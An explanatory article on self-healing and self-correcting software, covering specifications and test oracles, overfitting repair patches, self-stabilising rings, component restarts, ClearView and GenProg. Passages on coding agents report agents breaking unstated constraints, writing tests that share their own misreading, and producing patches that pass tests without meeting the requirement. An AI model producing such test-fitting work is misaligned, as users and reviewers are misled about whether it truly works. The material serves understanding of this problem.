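# Self-healing and self-correcting software, and why its steps are hard to explain

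## Specifications, tests and correct programs

Self-healing software deals with some of its own failures without waiting for a programmer. Examples range from a web server that restarts after a crash to a tool that tries changes to faulty code until the program works. Coding agents do something similar. They are language models (AI systems that produce text, including program code) that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop, often rewriting their own work several times before a person looks at it.

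People who build and use self-healing and self-correcting software can usually say what they asked for and what came out, but often not why the software took the steps it did in between. Whether that is a problem depends on how much one can know about a program without knowing how it was made, and therefore on what it means for a program to be correct.

A program is correct only relative to what somebody wanted from it. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, defines a bug as a deviation between the behaviour someone expected from a program run and what actually happened. He prefers "expected" to "intended" because he thinks the user's view counts here, not the engineer's. Whether the expectation comes from the user or the engineer, it has to be translated several times without losing its meaning before a machine can act on it.

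### From a wish to an output

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists the levels between what a user wants and a running program, using the example of a phone that blocks calls from call centres. The first is a specification, which states what the program should do in prose, tests or logic. The call filter might need to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming number against it, block calls from listed numbers and let others through. A programmer then chooses a procedure and writes it as source code, in a language such as Java or Python that trained people can read. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source code into machine code. The processor executes the machine code to block the call or let the phone ring.

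Things can go wrong at every step, starting with the first. The blacklist contains only numbers that somebody has already identified, so a call centre with a new number gets through. A clinic that sends its appointment reminders through a call centre gets blocked, because the phone's owner didn't think to mention it. In both cases the program meets its specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and shows that even a simple request can create one. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes code for the first reading, so a user who meant the second gets a program that looks correct but returns the wrong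 list.

Writing the specification in formal logic removes the ambiguity, but the specification can still differ from what the user intended. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) makes the general point that a formal specification may capture only part of what the user intended, so many different programs can satisfy it. The missing part was probably never in the text of the request, so comparing the specification with that text will not reveal it, and only the user can say whether the specification is right.

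Experimenters can measure some of this by giving a coding agent the same task with more or less information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so in 20,160 runs, using 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its context and manages its use of tools). When the goal was vague or missing, the share of runs that completed the intended task was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When constraints, such as a rule against opening protected information, were vague or missing, completion was only 2.1 points lower, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints was 73.0 points lower.

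Part of the first drop comes from agents that stopped to ask a question and got no reply, though stopping may have been sensible. Part of the second comes from the scoring, which held agents to rules that nobody had clearly told them. Still, the same thing can happen when a user forgets to mention a rule. The agent finishes the work, and the file may not show that it broke the rule.

The later steps can also fail. The programmer of the call filter might store blacklisted numbers with a country code and compare them with incoming numbers that lack one, so that nothing matches. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code. The phone might run out of memory, or have no connection when the list is due for an update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a flawed program, which departs from its specification, from a malfunctioning machine, which departs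 from the program that serves as its specification. The owner gets the same unwanted call in each case and can't tell from the call alone which step failed.

### Tests and oracles

People usually look for such failures by running the program and checking its output. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The oracle may be an assertion (a condition, written in code, that the output must meet), a reference program or a person. A test suite is a set of tests for the same program.

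The hard part of a test is the oracle, which determines whether the program's output is correct. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that should return true for leap years. To check its output for 1900, the oracle needs some source of knowledge about that year. One source is the calendar rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so the correct output is false. But people also produce tests by recording what the existing code returns. If that code only checks divisibility by 4, it returns true for 1900, the recorded test expects true, and the faulty program passes. If a programmer later fixes the function, the test fails. Such an oracle detects changes, but it treats any faulty outputs recorded from the original code as correct. In the research Mughal and Bilal reviewed on oracles that involve language models, just over half of the oracles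 use no specification.

People can also disagree about the right output. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that the common assumption that each system has one true oracle is unreasonable, because one engineer or user may expect something that another does not.

Even with a perfect oracle, testing is limited by how many inputs anyone can try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and one multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that testing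 can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence.

That is slightly too strong, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. When there are few possible inputs, testing them all proves the function correct. A passing test also shows that the program is correct for the input it used. For most programs, however, a test suite covers only a sample of the inputs. The leap-year function has to be right for every year, but countless wrong functions would pass a suite that checks 1900, 2000 and 2024, including one that stores those three answers and returns false for everything else. Someone who had only the suite could not tell which function its author wanted. This does little harm when a programmer writes the function with the calendar rule in mind and uses the tests to catch slips, but it does more when the tests are the only guide to writing the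 code.

### A patch that passes its tests

Automatic repair is often in that position. A patch is a change to a program's code meant to remove a fault, and many repair tools look for one that makes a given test suite pass. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The function, slightly rewritten below, should copy *n* characters from an array called src into an array called dest and return the number copied.

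```c
int lenStrncpy(char src[], char dest[], int n) {
    int index = -1;
    if (!src || !dest) return 0;    // an array is missing
    while (++index < n) {
        dest[index] = src[index];   // can run past the end of either array
    }
    return index;
}
```

An array is a row of slots numbered from 0. Each time round, the loop raises index by one, compares it with *n*, and copies one character if index is still smaller. Nothing in the code takes account of how long the two arrays are. If *n* exceeds the length of either, the loop reads or writes past the end, which is a buffer overflow. There are three tests:

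| src | dest | n | Output of the faulty code | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOF | COM | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DHT | APP0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| APP0 | DQT | 4 | crash | 3 |

In the last test, the destination has three slots and *n* is 4, so the code writes the fourth character outside the array. The other two tests already pass and are used during repair to detect patches that break something.

One patch that makes all three tests pass replaces the loop condition `++index < n` with `++index < n && index < 3`, so the loop copies at most three characters. This changes nothing when *n* is 3. In the failing test, the added condition stops the loop after three characters, when `index` reaches 3, and the function returns 3 as expected.

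The patch is still wrong. If a caller requests five characters and both arrays have room for ten, the patched function copies only three. If a caller requests three characters and the destination has two slots, the function overflows, so the patch has not removed the original fault. The 3 in the new condition is the answer that all three tests share, and it has no basis in the requirement.

This is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every check its makers applied. A correct patch does what people intended on all inputs that matter, including untested ones. The patch here overfits, which means it passes the checks used to build or select it but fails the requirement those checks were meant to test. Overfitting is common enough to have its own research literature.

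A correct patch can differ from the one a developer would have written. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developers' own. So a test can also wrongly reject a good patch, for instance by requiring the exact wording of a message. The paper adds that once a tool has used a test to choose a patch, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence about the patch.

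Noller and colleagues contrast the three tests with another kind of specification, the constraint `index < sizeof(src) && index < sizeof(dest)`, where sizeof stands for the number of characters an array can hold. (In real C, sizeof would not give that number for an array passed to a function, so the constraint is best read as a condition on the program, not as code to paste in.) A repair tool called ExtractFix infers such constraints from a template for buffer overflows. If the constraint holds every time the loop accesses the arrays, no input can cause the overflow, including inputs nobody tested. Adding the two comparisons to the loop condition ensures this, and the repaired program also passes the three tests.

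But the constraint covers only the overflow, and Noller and colleagues warn that such a guarantee does not extend to the rest of what a function should do. The tests in their table compare only the returned number. If the copying line were changed to write the letter x into each slot of dest, and the two comparisons were kept, the function would satisfy the constraint and pass all three tests without copying anything from src. It is also unclear what should happen when a caller asks for ten characters and there is room for six. The function could copy six without reporting an error, or it could copy none and report one. The expected output of the third test suggests the former, but that is only one case, so somebody would have to ask the person who wanted the function.

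### Recovery, repair and self-correction

Fixing the string copy means changing its code, but much of what people call self-healing leaves the code unchanged. Schneider, Barker and Dobson (2013), in *A Survey of Self-Healing Systems Frameworks*, use the word for systems that detect faulty states and recover from them. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) treats "self-healing" and "automatic recovery" as other names for runtime repair, which it takes to include changes to the code. Monperrus lists healing, self-correcting and self-recovering among the many names for what he regards as a single concept. The differences affect what one can check afterwards, so it helps to have a separate word for each meaning.

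Recovery returns a running program to an acceptable state without changing its source code. For example, if the call filter freezes, the phone can restart it. The filter then works again, but whatever froze it is still in the code and may freeze it again.

Repair removes a fault by changing the program's code. For example, the filter might crash whenever a caller withholds their number, because the code tries to look up a number that does not exist. A repair tool could add a check for a missing number just before the lookup. Monperrus describes a tool called PAR that has a template for this common fix.

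In self-correction, a system revises its own earlier output or its own code. A coding agent drafts the filter, runs some tests, and rewrites the draft when one fails, before handing it over. Lahiri says current coding tools work in this cycle of writing, testing and iterating, often with nobody watching. Self-correction can overlap with repair, since the agent may be removing a fault from code, but in self-correction the agent is revising its own work. If it also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misreading of the request. Wu and colleagues raise this worry about tests that agents generate for themselves.

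After any of the three, somebody has to decide whether to rely on the program, often with little information besides the specification and the output. If the oracle was right, they can conclude that the program did what it should on the tested inputs. A formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a specification written in logic. If there is also one of these, they can conclude that the program meets the specification for every input it covers, though the specification may still miss what the user wanted.

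Dijkstra argued that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, so a convincing case for its correctness has to draw on its internal structure. He wanted programmers to build programs whose structure made such a case possible. When a search procedure or a coding agent has produced the code, anyone can still read its structure, but the reasons for that structure may be unavailable, which is roughly what opacity means here. It is not obvious that those reasons are needed, because Dijkstra's argument concerns a program's structure and not how its author arrived at it. This leaves open what someone who sees only the specification and the output can justifiably conclude, and whether knowing the steps in between would justify concluding more.

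## Programs that recover while they run

Recovery leaves the source code unchanged, so whether it worked depends on the program's state, the values it holds in memory at a given moment. The best assurance an operator (a person who keeps a system running) could have is a proof that the program returns to an acceptable state from any other state. Such proofs exist for some small systems. Most software recovers by cruder methods, which often work although nobody can prove that they will.

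### Recovery from any state

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, considered machines that have to take turns, for example at using a shared device, when each machine can read only its own state and its neighbours'. He said that a machine has a "privilege" when it may make a move. In his designs, the whole system is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine has a privilege. In the earlier designs he knew of, a system that entered an illegitimate state could, and usually did, stay there forever.

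A self-stabilising system has two properties, convergence and closure. Convergence means that the system reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever its starting state and the order of the moves. Closure means that every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state, so the system stays legitimate until something outside disturbs it.

Dijkstra's simplest solution places machines 0 to *N* in a ring. Each holds a whole number from 0 to *K* − 1, where *K* is larger than *N*, and there are two rules:

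- Machine 0 has a privilege when its number equals its left neighbour's. Its move adds 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after *K* − 1.
- Any other machine has a privilege when its number differs from its left neighbour's. Its move copies the neighbour's number.

Take four machines and *K* = 4, and suppose a fault has left them holding 2, 0, 3 and 2. The left neighbour of machine 0 is machine 3, which also holds 2, so machine 0 may move. The other three differ from their left neighbours, so they may move too. Where several machines have privileges, the order is arbitrary, and one possible run goes like this:

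| Machine that moves | Numbers held by machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0 | 3, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

After three moves only one machine has a privilege, and from then on the privilege travels round the ring. A different order would also have worked. If machine 1 had moved first and machine 2 next, all four machines would have held the value 2 after two moves.

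Dijkstra left out the proof, but the argument is short. Some machine can always move, because if machines 1 to 3 all match their left neighbours, then all four numbers are equal and machine 0 may move. Only machine 0 can bring a new number into the ring, since the others just copy. Machines 1 to 3 hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so at least one is missing among them (here it is 1). They can't copy forever without a move by machine 0, so machine 0 keeps counting up and eventually holds the missing number. It can't move again until machine 3 holds that number too, and the number can only get there through machines 1 and 2. By that time all four are equal and exactly one machine has a privilege.

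This covers every possible corruption of the four numbers, provided the two rules stay intact. An operator has no recovery event to look at, because the same rules do both the ordinary work and the recovery. For example, machine 2 holds 3 and has 0 on its left in both the corrupted starting state and the legitimate state three moves later. Its rule uses only those two numbers, so it makes the same move in both states.

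### Control loops and restarts

Few programs come with a proof like this. IBM's autonomic computing programme, which Kephart and Chess set out in 2003, instead adds a manager that runs alongside the system and repeats four phases. The manager monitors the system by collecting measurements, analyses them for signs of trouble, plans a response and executes it. The phases usually share a store of knowledge, such as the results of earlier responses.

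The most common response to a failure is a restart. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues point out that a restart returns software to its start state, which is often the state people have tested and understood best. Restarting works on many failures whose cause nobody has found. But it is slow and loses work in progress, so they tried restarting only the faulty component.

The test system was an auction site modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated users per server. A monitor flagged failed responses. A recovery manager mapped each web address to the components that handle it, and every failed request added to the score of each component on its path. When a score passed a threshold the researchers had set by hand, the manager destroyed and recreated the component. If failures continued, it restarted larger and larger parts, up to the operating system, and finally called a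 person.

Restarting a single component took between 411 and 601 milliseconds on average, compared with 19,083 for the whole server process. In a run with three injected faults, 11,752 requests failed when the researchers restarted the process each time, and 233 failed when they restarted components. Part of that difference comes from the set-up, in which the server kept users' session data where it would survive a component restart but not a process restart.

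The method also requires programmers to keep important data outside the components, in a database or similar store, because a restart may otherwise lose or damage it. For 19 of the 26 fault types that Candea and colleagues injected, the site needed at most a restart of its web front end or one component to resume service. In four of those 19, somebody still had to correct the database by hand because the fault had put in a wrong but valid value, such as another user's ID, and a restart doesn't correct saved data.

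Candea and colleagues also compared acting immediately with waiting for a diagnosis. In one experiment, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting. Restarting a component made 78 requests fail on average and might fix the problem, while restarting the process made 3,917 fail. An operator could therefore restart the wrong component 49 times before restarting the right one, and still lose slightly fewer requests than with a single process restart. When recovery loses so few requests, diagnosis can wait, and there is less pressure to diagnose the problem at all.

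One self-healing service deals with memory leaks by monitoring free memory. When less than about 350 megabytes is free, it restarts components one at a time until about 800 megabytes is free, and records how much memory each restart released. The next time memory runs low, it starts with the component that released the most. These restarts recover leaked memory but don't fix the leak in the code. In a 30-minute test, 1,383 requests failed with this method, compared with 11,915 when the whole process was restarted instead.

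### Carrying on past an error

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) tried having the program ignore the error and keep running. They changed a compiler for the C language to add checks to memory accesses. The added code discards any value the program tries to write outside an array, and makes up a value when the program tries to read from outside one. The made-up values run through the small whole numbers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. They vary because some loops stop only when they reach a particular value. One file manager in the study searched past the end of an array for a slash, and would have searched forever if the made-up values had never included one.

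The mail program Mutt shows why this can turn out well. Mutt converts folder names from one character encoding to another and reserves twice the original length for the result. In rare cases the result needs 7/3 of the original length, and the program writes past the end of the reserved space. Mutt then crashes if it was built with an ordinary compiler, but with the modified one it drops the excess characters and requests a folder with the cut-off name from the mail server. The server replies that no such folder exists. Mutt handles this as it would a mistyped name, and the user can go on reading mail in other folders.

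This kind of recovery can also produce wrong results. The string-copying function from the previous section crashed when it was called to copy four characters into three slots. Under this compiler, it would copy three, drop the fourth and return 4 instead of the 3 the test requires. The caller would have a wrong count and no error message.

Rinard and colleagues tested five widely used programs with known memory errors, and all five kept working through inputs that triggered those errors. They also ran their project's website on the modified Apache web server for nine months, with around 400 outside requests a day and periodic attacks, and received no complaints. The results are encouraging, but the researchers judged for themselves whether the behaviour after an error was acceptable, and they chose programs where they expected the method to do well. A server mostly handles one request at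 a time, so a wrong value produced during one seldom reaches another.

### Learning what normal looks like

Failure-oblivious computing applies the same rule to every program. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) instead describes ClearView, a system that derives its responses from the behaviour of the particular program. ClearView changes the machine code while the program runs and does not need the source code. One attack on the web browser Firefox illustrates the steps. A malicious page makes Firefox compute a negative length for a piece of text. The copying routine treats the negative number as a huge positive one and writes the attacker's data far beyond where it belongs, until the processor starts executing that data as code.

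1. Before any attack, ClearView records values that Firefox uses while it loads harmless pages. From these it infers invariants, conditions that held every time the program reached a given instruction. One was that the length of this text is at least 1.
2. When the attack comes, a monitor detects a jump to code that is not part of the program. It shuts Firefox down and reports the location.
3. ClearView adds checks for the invariants near that location, in this case 52 of them, and waits for the attack to recur. After two more attacks it selects the invariants that failed just before each shutdown and held at all other times.
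4. It generates patches that enforce these invariants. Here the patch sets the length to 1 whenever it is lower.
5. It installs a patch and watches. If Firefox runs for ten seconds without failing or crashing, the patch provisionally counts as a success. Each patch has a score of (*s* − *f*) + *b*, where *s* is its number of successes, *f* its failures, and *b* a bonus that it loses at its first failure. ClearView always uses the patch with the highest score.

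Other invariants are that one value never exceeds another, or that a value is always one of a small set. The second kind matters when Firefox is about to call a function whose address an attacker may have changed. ClearView can substitute a function that was called at that point during learning, skip the call, or return early from the surrounding procedure. Two of the attacks exploited the same kind of mistake, a missing check on an object's type. By trying the repairs, ClearView found that substituting a known function stopped the harm in one attack but failed in the other, where skipping the call worked.

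DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid for a hostile trial of ClearView, held at MIT in February 2008. Eleven engineers from the company Sparta attacked a small group of computers running Firefox 1.0.0 under ClearView, and engineers from Mitre refereed. The attackers had ClearView's source code, documentation, list of learned invariants and its developers' notes on its weaknesses. They also chose 57 ordinary web pages, which the developers had not seen, to check whether patches did damage. An attack counted as successful if it stopped Firefox from working, made ClearView patch the browser in response to a harmless page, or led to a patch that changed how harmless pages looked or behaved.

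The attackers prepared exploits for ten faults. ClearView stopped the attackers' code from running in all ten cases, and for seven it produced a patch that let Firefox keep running through the attack. It successfully patched two more after the developers changed a setting for one and added learning pages for the other. The tenth would have needed an invariant about a sum of lengths, which ClearView could not express. A successful patch took 4.9 minutes on average, compared with the 28 days that Perkins and colleagues cite for developers to write and distribute a fix. The attackers found no difference between the patched and unpatched browser on the 57 pages.

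That is strong evidence for the attacks tried, since the attackers knew so much, but it may not hold for others. The developers had trained ClearView on only twelve pages, picked to exercise parts of Firefox with known weaknesses, so it might have no useful invariant for an attack on some other part. Protection also slowed Firefox, which took 22.7 seconds to load the 57 pages with all monitors running and 7.5 seconds without them.

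The 57 pages are also only a sample. The patch that sets the length to 1 uses that number because the learning pages never produced an empty text at that instruction. If an ordinary page did, the patch would change a correct 0 into a 1. The Firefox developers' fix checks for a negative length, which is the actual mistake.

### Whether to stop or continue

Failure-oblivious computing and ClearView are both based on the assumption that a program should keep running after an error. Many engineers would rather have it stop. Rinard and colleagues give the usual reason: an invalid memory access shows that the programmer failed to foresee something, so nobody has considered what the program will do next. They accept this as an unavoidable drawback of their method. In a payroll program, an invented number could pass through every later calculation and produce a plausible salary. After a crash, somebody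 at least knows that something is wrong, and a restart returns the program to a tested state. Rinard and colleagues also worry that programmers may put less effort into removing faults once they know the program will keep running anyway.

But stopping a program also causes problems. *Self-defending software* (Ernst, Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2009) lists lost data, the time a restart takes, and the attacker's ability to shut the program down again by repeating the attack. In the mail program Pine, a single message with an unusual sender field made the version that stops at errors shut down each time it loaded the mailbox. The user couldn't read any mail until they had removed the message by other means. The mail server Sendmail made a harmless memory error every time it checked for messages, so a version that stopped at errors could not run at all.

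Whether it is safer for a program to continue after an error or stop depends mostly on how much of the later computation a wrong value can affect and whether a wrong answer is worse than none. The evidence favours continuing for a mail reader or a web server. But researchers who built systems that keep programs running advise against continuing when a program's later steps all depend on the earlier ones. Rinard and colleagues give numerical software as an example, and Perkins and colleagues give compilers.

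Human maintainers seem to prefer to stop, or at least abandon the current operation. Perkins and colleagues compared ClearView's patches with the official Firefox fixes and found that the official fixes tended to abandon the operation, while ClearView's tended to continue with more of the normal code. They attribute this to the maintainers wanting a fix whose effect they could easily reason about. If so, the maintainers gave up some function to be surer of the result.

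### Trained models in the loop

A person could write most of the rules described so far in a few lines each. Newer tools replace parts of the control loop with trained models. *AI-driven self-healing across the edge–cloud continuum* (Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 99 studies, published from 2021 onwards, of such tools for systems spread over many machines.

For monitoring, many of the studies use autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal measurements and rebuild them. If the network rebuilds a new measurement badly, the tool reports an anomaly. ClearView works on a similar idea, but an operator can read its invariants, such as "the length is at least 1", while a neural network contains no comparable list. For diagnosis, some tools estimate how much each measurement contributed to an alarm, and others look for the order in which trouble spread between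 components. For choosing a response, the dominant method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, often in a simulation, and learns to choose those that earn a higher score. Researchers have applied it to moving tasks between computers and to reconfiguring power grids. Language models have also begun to plan and carry out recovery steps in cloud systems, and to write patches.

Recovery methods that learn from data can handle more measurements and more kinds of failure than hand-set thresholds. But they have trouble with serious failures, where recovery matters most, because these are rare and provide few training examples. If the score used in training differs from what the operators need, the model learns the wrong behaviour. Bonilla and colleagues find that the literature often lacks the rigorous testing needed to show that an automatically generated repair introduces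 no new faults. They also note that it is hard to tell whether a recovery restored correct behaviour or only hid a deeper problem.

It is hard to say how much of this runs without human approval. The review covers peer-reviewed research but leaves out company reports and white papers, so it doesn't give a full count of what firms have installed. It describes trust as a major barrier, with operators reluctant to let a tool apply a fix by itself in a live system, and calls for more studies to close the gap between published algorithms and industrial use. This suggests unsupervised use of the newer methods is still limited, though simple automatic restarts have run without approval for decades.

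### What an operator can learn afterwards

| Method | Available record of what happened | Available grounds for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilising ring | None, unless somebody adds a log | A proof, made in advance, that any order of moves ends well |
| Component restart | Which parts restarted, and whether failures stopped | The parts lay on the path of failed requests |
| Failure-oblivious computing | An optional log of invalid accesses | A fixed rule that applies to every such access |
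| ClearView | Location of the failure, invariants involved, patches tried and how each did | The invariant failed whenever the attack succeeded in reaching that point, and the patch then survived |
| Trained models | Measurements, alarms and actions, if the tool stores them | Sometimes an estimate of which measurements mattered |

The self-stabilizing ring has the most complete explanation of why recovery works, but it keeps no record of having recovered. With component restarts, an operator can have a full list of what restarted and when, and still not know what was wrong. The failure-oblivious log records that the program read an invalid location, but not what happened to the invented value afterwards. Rinard and colleagues admit that hiding errors is one of the aims of their method.

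ClearView gives maintainers the most information, and Perkins and colleagues intended its report to help maintainers find the underlying fault. But the report contains only a correlation and a list of trials. It can show that skipping a call worked where substituting a function had failed, but somebody would have to study Firefox's code to find out why. For the attack with the negative length, Perkins and colleagues also did not record how many of the 52 invariants matched the failure, and by the time they wrote the paper they could no longer recreate the conditions to find out.

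## Repair by search and by constraint solving

ClearView kept Firefox running through an attack, but the maintainers still had to find the mistake in the source code and correct it. Repair tools are meant to do that work. Most are designed to make a failing test suite pass, so they have to select a place in the code to change and generate the new code to put there.

### Finding the place to change

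Suppose a shop charges 5 pounds for delivery but nothing on orders over 20 pounds, and a programmer has typed 10 instead of 20:

```c
int delivery(int x) {    // x is the value of the order
    int fee = 5;         // line 1
    if (x > 10)          // line 2, should be x > 20
        fee = 0;         // line 3
    return fee;          // line 4
}
```

Four tests check orders of 3, 8, 15 and 30 pounds, with expected fees of 5, 5, 5 and 0. The function passes all of them except the 15-pound test, where it returns 0 instead of 5.

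Fault localisation ranks the statements of a program by how suspicious they are, using a record of which tests ran which statements. A common way to score a statement *s* is the Ochiai formula:

score(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √( *F* × (failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)) )

Here failed(*s*) is the number of failing tests that run the statement, passed(*s*) is the number of passing tests that run it, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. A statement scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

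| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |

Line 3 ranks first, although the mistake is on line 2. Every test runs line 2, so it scores no higher than the harmless lines 1 and 4, while line 3 runs only when the condition allows it. The score measures how closely running a line is associated with failing, and a repair tool uses it only to decide which line to try first. The choice of formula may not matter much. *SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) used an older formula, Tarantula, which also ranks line 3 first here, and reports that switching to Ochiai had a negligible effect on its repairs.

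### Searching among existing statements

GenProg is the best-known tool that repairs programs by search. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) extended it. Genetic programming imitates biological evolution by keeping a population of programs, copying the fitter ones, recombining them and changing them at random. There are far too many possible programs to search without restriction, so GenProg inserts only statements that already occur in the program. The assumption is that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written a similar one elsewhere.

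Weimer and colleagues explain the method with a function that prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger:

```c
void gcd(int a, int b) {
    if (a == 0) {
        printf("%d", b);
    }
    while (b != 0)
        if (a > b)
            a = a - b;
        else
            b = b - a;
    printf("%d", a);
    exit(0);
}
```

If a is 0 and b is 55, the function correctly prints 55 but then subtracts 0 from 55 forever. It therefore fails the test gcd(0, 55), which should print 55 and stop, but passes the test gcd(1071, 1029), which should print 21.

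GenProg uses a simpler form of fault localisation. Each statement that the failing test runs gets a weight of 1, or 0.01 if a passing test also runs it. All other statements get 0, and GenProg never changes them, though it may copy them. In this function, only the first printf has a weight of 1.

To make a variant, GenProg makes two random draws for each weighted statement. The first succeeds with a probability equal to the statement's weight, the second with a fixed probability, such as 0.06. If both succeed, GenProg deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement, each with equal probability. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program. Weimer and colleagues count ten statements in this program, so the chance that a single pass inserts exit(0) after the first printf is 0.06 × 1/3 × 1/10, or one in 500. A given insertion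 is a hundred times less likely at a statement with weight 0.01.

GenProg then compiles each variant and runs the tests. In the 2009 experiments, a variant earned 1 point for passing each test that the original program passed, and 10 points for passing the one that the original failed. With one test of each kind, the faulty function scores 1 and a repaired one scores 11. A function that prints b and exits scores 10, because it handles gcd(0, 55) correctly but prints 1029 where it should print 21. Its fitness is therefore ten times the original's, even though it no longer computes divisors. It can't end the search, though, because that requires a full score.

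Each generation had 40 variants. GenProg discarded those that scored 0, including the roughly 32% that did not compile. It drew 20 parents from the rest, with probability proportional to their scores. It then applied crossover to each parent, which means lining up two programs statement by statement, picking a cut-off point and swapping everything after it. For example, cutting programs P1 P2 P3 P4 and Q1 Q2 Q3 Q4 after the second statement gives P1 P2 Q3 Q4 and Q1 Q2 P3 P4. In the 2009 version, one partner was always the original program. Le Goues and colleagues crossed variants with each other and found that it made little difference. GenProg then mutated all the parents and offspring again, and repeated the cycle until a variant passed every test or ten generations were complete.

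A successful variant of the divisor function might begin like this:

```c
if (a == 0) {
    printf("%d", b);
    exit(0);       // inserted
    a = a - b;     // inserted
}
```

The second insertion never runs, because the program has already exited. Unneeded edits like this are common, so GenProg finishes by minimising the patch. It compares the variant with the original, lists the differences as separate edits, and discards edits as long as all tests still pass. It stops when removing any single remaining edit would make a test fail. Here only exit(0) is left, which is a correct fix. For one dictionary program, minimisation took ten rounds of testing to cut 32 edits down to a patch of 11 lines.

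Weimer and colleagues ran GenProg 100 times on each of ten C programs, about 63,000 lines in total, and it repaired every program at least once. The success rate ranged from 5% to 100%, and was 54% for the divisor function. A successful trial took about three minutes on average. The variant it found had typically gone through only about two mutations, which fits the researchers' description of the method as "a heuristic-guided random search". Le Goues and colleagues later reported an average success rate of 77% on 16 programs. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues repaired 55 of 105 bugs for about 8 dollars each.

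These counts are of plausible patches, whose quality depends heavily on the tests. One of the ten programs was a web server that accepted whatever length a client stated for its data, even a negative one. When Weimer and colleagues left out the test for sending data, GenProg's patch made the server reject all requests that sent data. With that one test included, the patch sent the data through another part of the program, which already checked the length. In a tool that tidies up source code, GenProg fixed an infinite loop by removing the handling of one kind of comment, which no test covered.

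A complete log of a GenProg run could contain every random draw, every variant and every score. For the line exit(0), it would show that a draw picked this statement for this place and that all the tests then passed. It would contain no further reason for the choice, because only chance and the weights determined it. Weimer and colleagues decided against keeping even the sequence of operations as a description of the patch, because the operations overlap and the list gets long. The minimised patch comes from comparing two finished programs, so it doesn't show developers how the change came about. Minimisation does establish that removing any one of the remaining edits makes at least one test fail.

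### Solving for the missing expression

GenProg cannot repair the delivery function, because the function's only condition gives the same result for 15 and 30. However GenProg rearranges the statements, the function cannot charge for one order and not the other. Nguyen and colleagues' tool SemFix first works out what the faulty expression should have returned, then constructs a new expression that returns it.

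It takes the suspicious lines in order, so it would begin with line 3. The value assigned there would have to be 5 when x is 15 and 0 when x is 30. No combination of sums and differences of x, fee and whole-number constants gives both, so a tool limited to these would move on. (SemFix can also build an expression that chooses between two values, so it might put a second condition into line 3 and never reach the actual mistake.)

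On line 2, the tool replaces `x > 10` with an unknown condition f(x). The fee is 0 if the condition is true and 5 if it is false, so each test determines what the unknown must return:

| Order value x | Expected fee | Required value of f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | false |
| 15 | 5 | false |
| 30 | 0 | true |

The order of 3 pounds adds the requirement that f(3) be false. The repair constraint combines all four requirements. A condition that is always true or always false can't meet it, but `x > 15`, `x > 29` and `x == 30` all do. The shop wanted `x > 20`, but nothing in the constraint favours 20. Two more tests, for orders of 20 and 21 pounds, would rule out every condition of the form `x > c` except `x > 20`.

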